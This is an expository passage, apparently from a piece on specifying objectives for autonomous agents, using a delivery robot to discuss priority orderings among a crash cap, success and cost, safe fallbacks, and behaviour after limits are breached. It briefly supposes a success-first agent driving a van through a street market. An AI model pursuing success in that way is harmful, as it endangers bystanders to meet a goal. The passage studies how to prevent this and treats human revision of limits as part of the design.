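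A clear order of priority avoids this: the robot could be required first to keep to the crash cap, then to meet the success threshold if it can, and only then to save money. GUBS puts success first, so it would have sent the van through the street market. Under this order, the robot stays at home and reports that it can't do the job. The drawback is that the robot would give up any number of deliveries to avoid exceeding the cap by a tiny amount, so the people in charge need a way to revise the cap when the robot reports a conflict.

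Stopping isn't always safe, either. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a van shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. So before each action, the agent has to check that it will still be able to reach a safe fallback afterwards. Anytime constraints build in this kind of check for budgets.

The specification also has to cover what the agent should do after it breaks a limit. Tiered limits help at first, because an agent that has broken a lower limit still has the higher ones to respect. Once it has broken the highest, it is in the same position as the van after a traffic jam, and it will go back to saving money unless instructed otherwise. It could be instructed to minimise further harm, even if the run already counts as a catastrophe.
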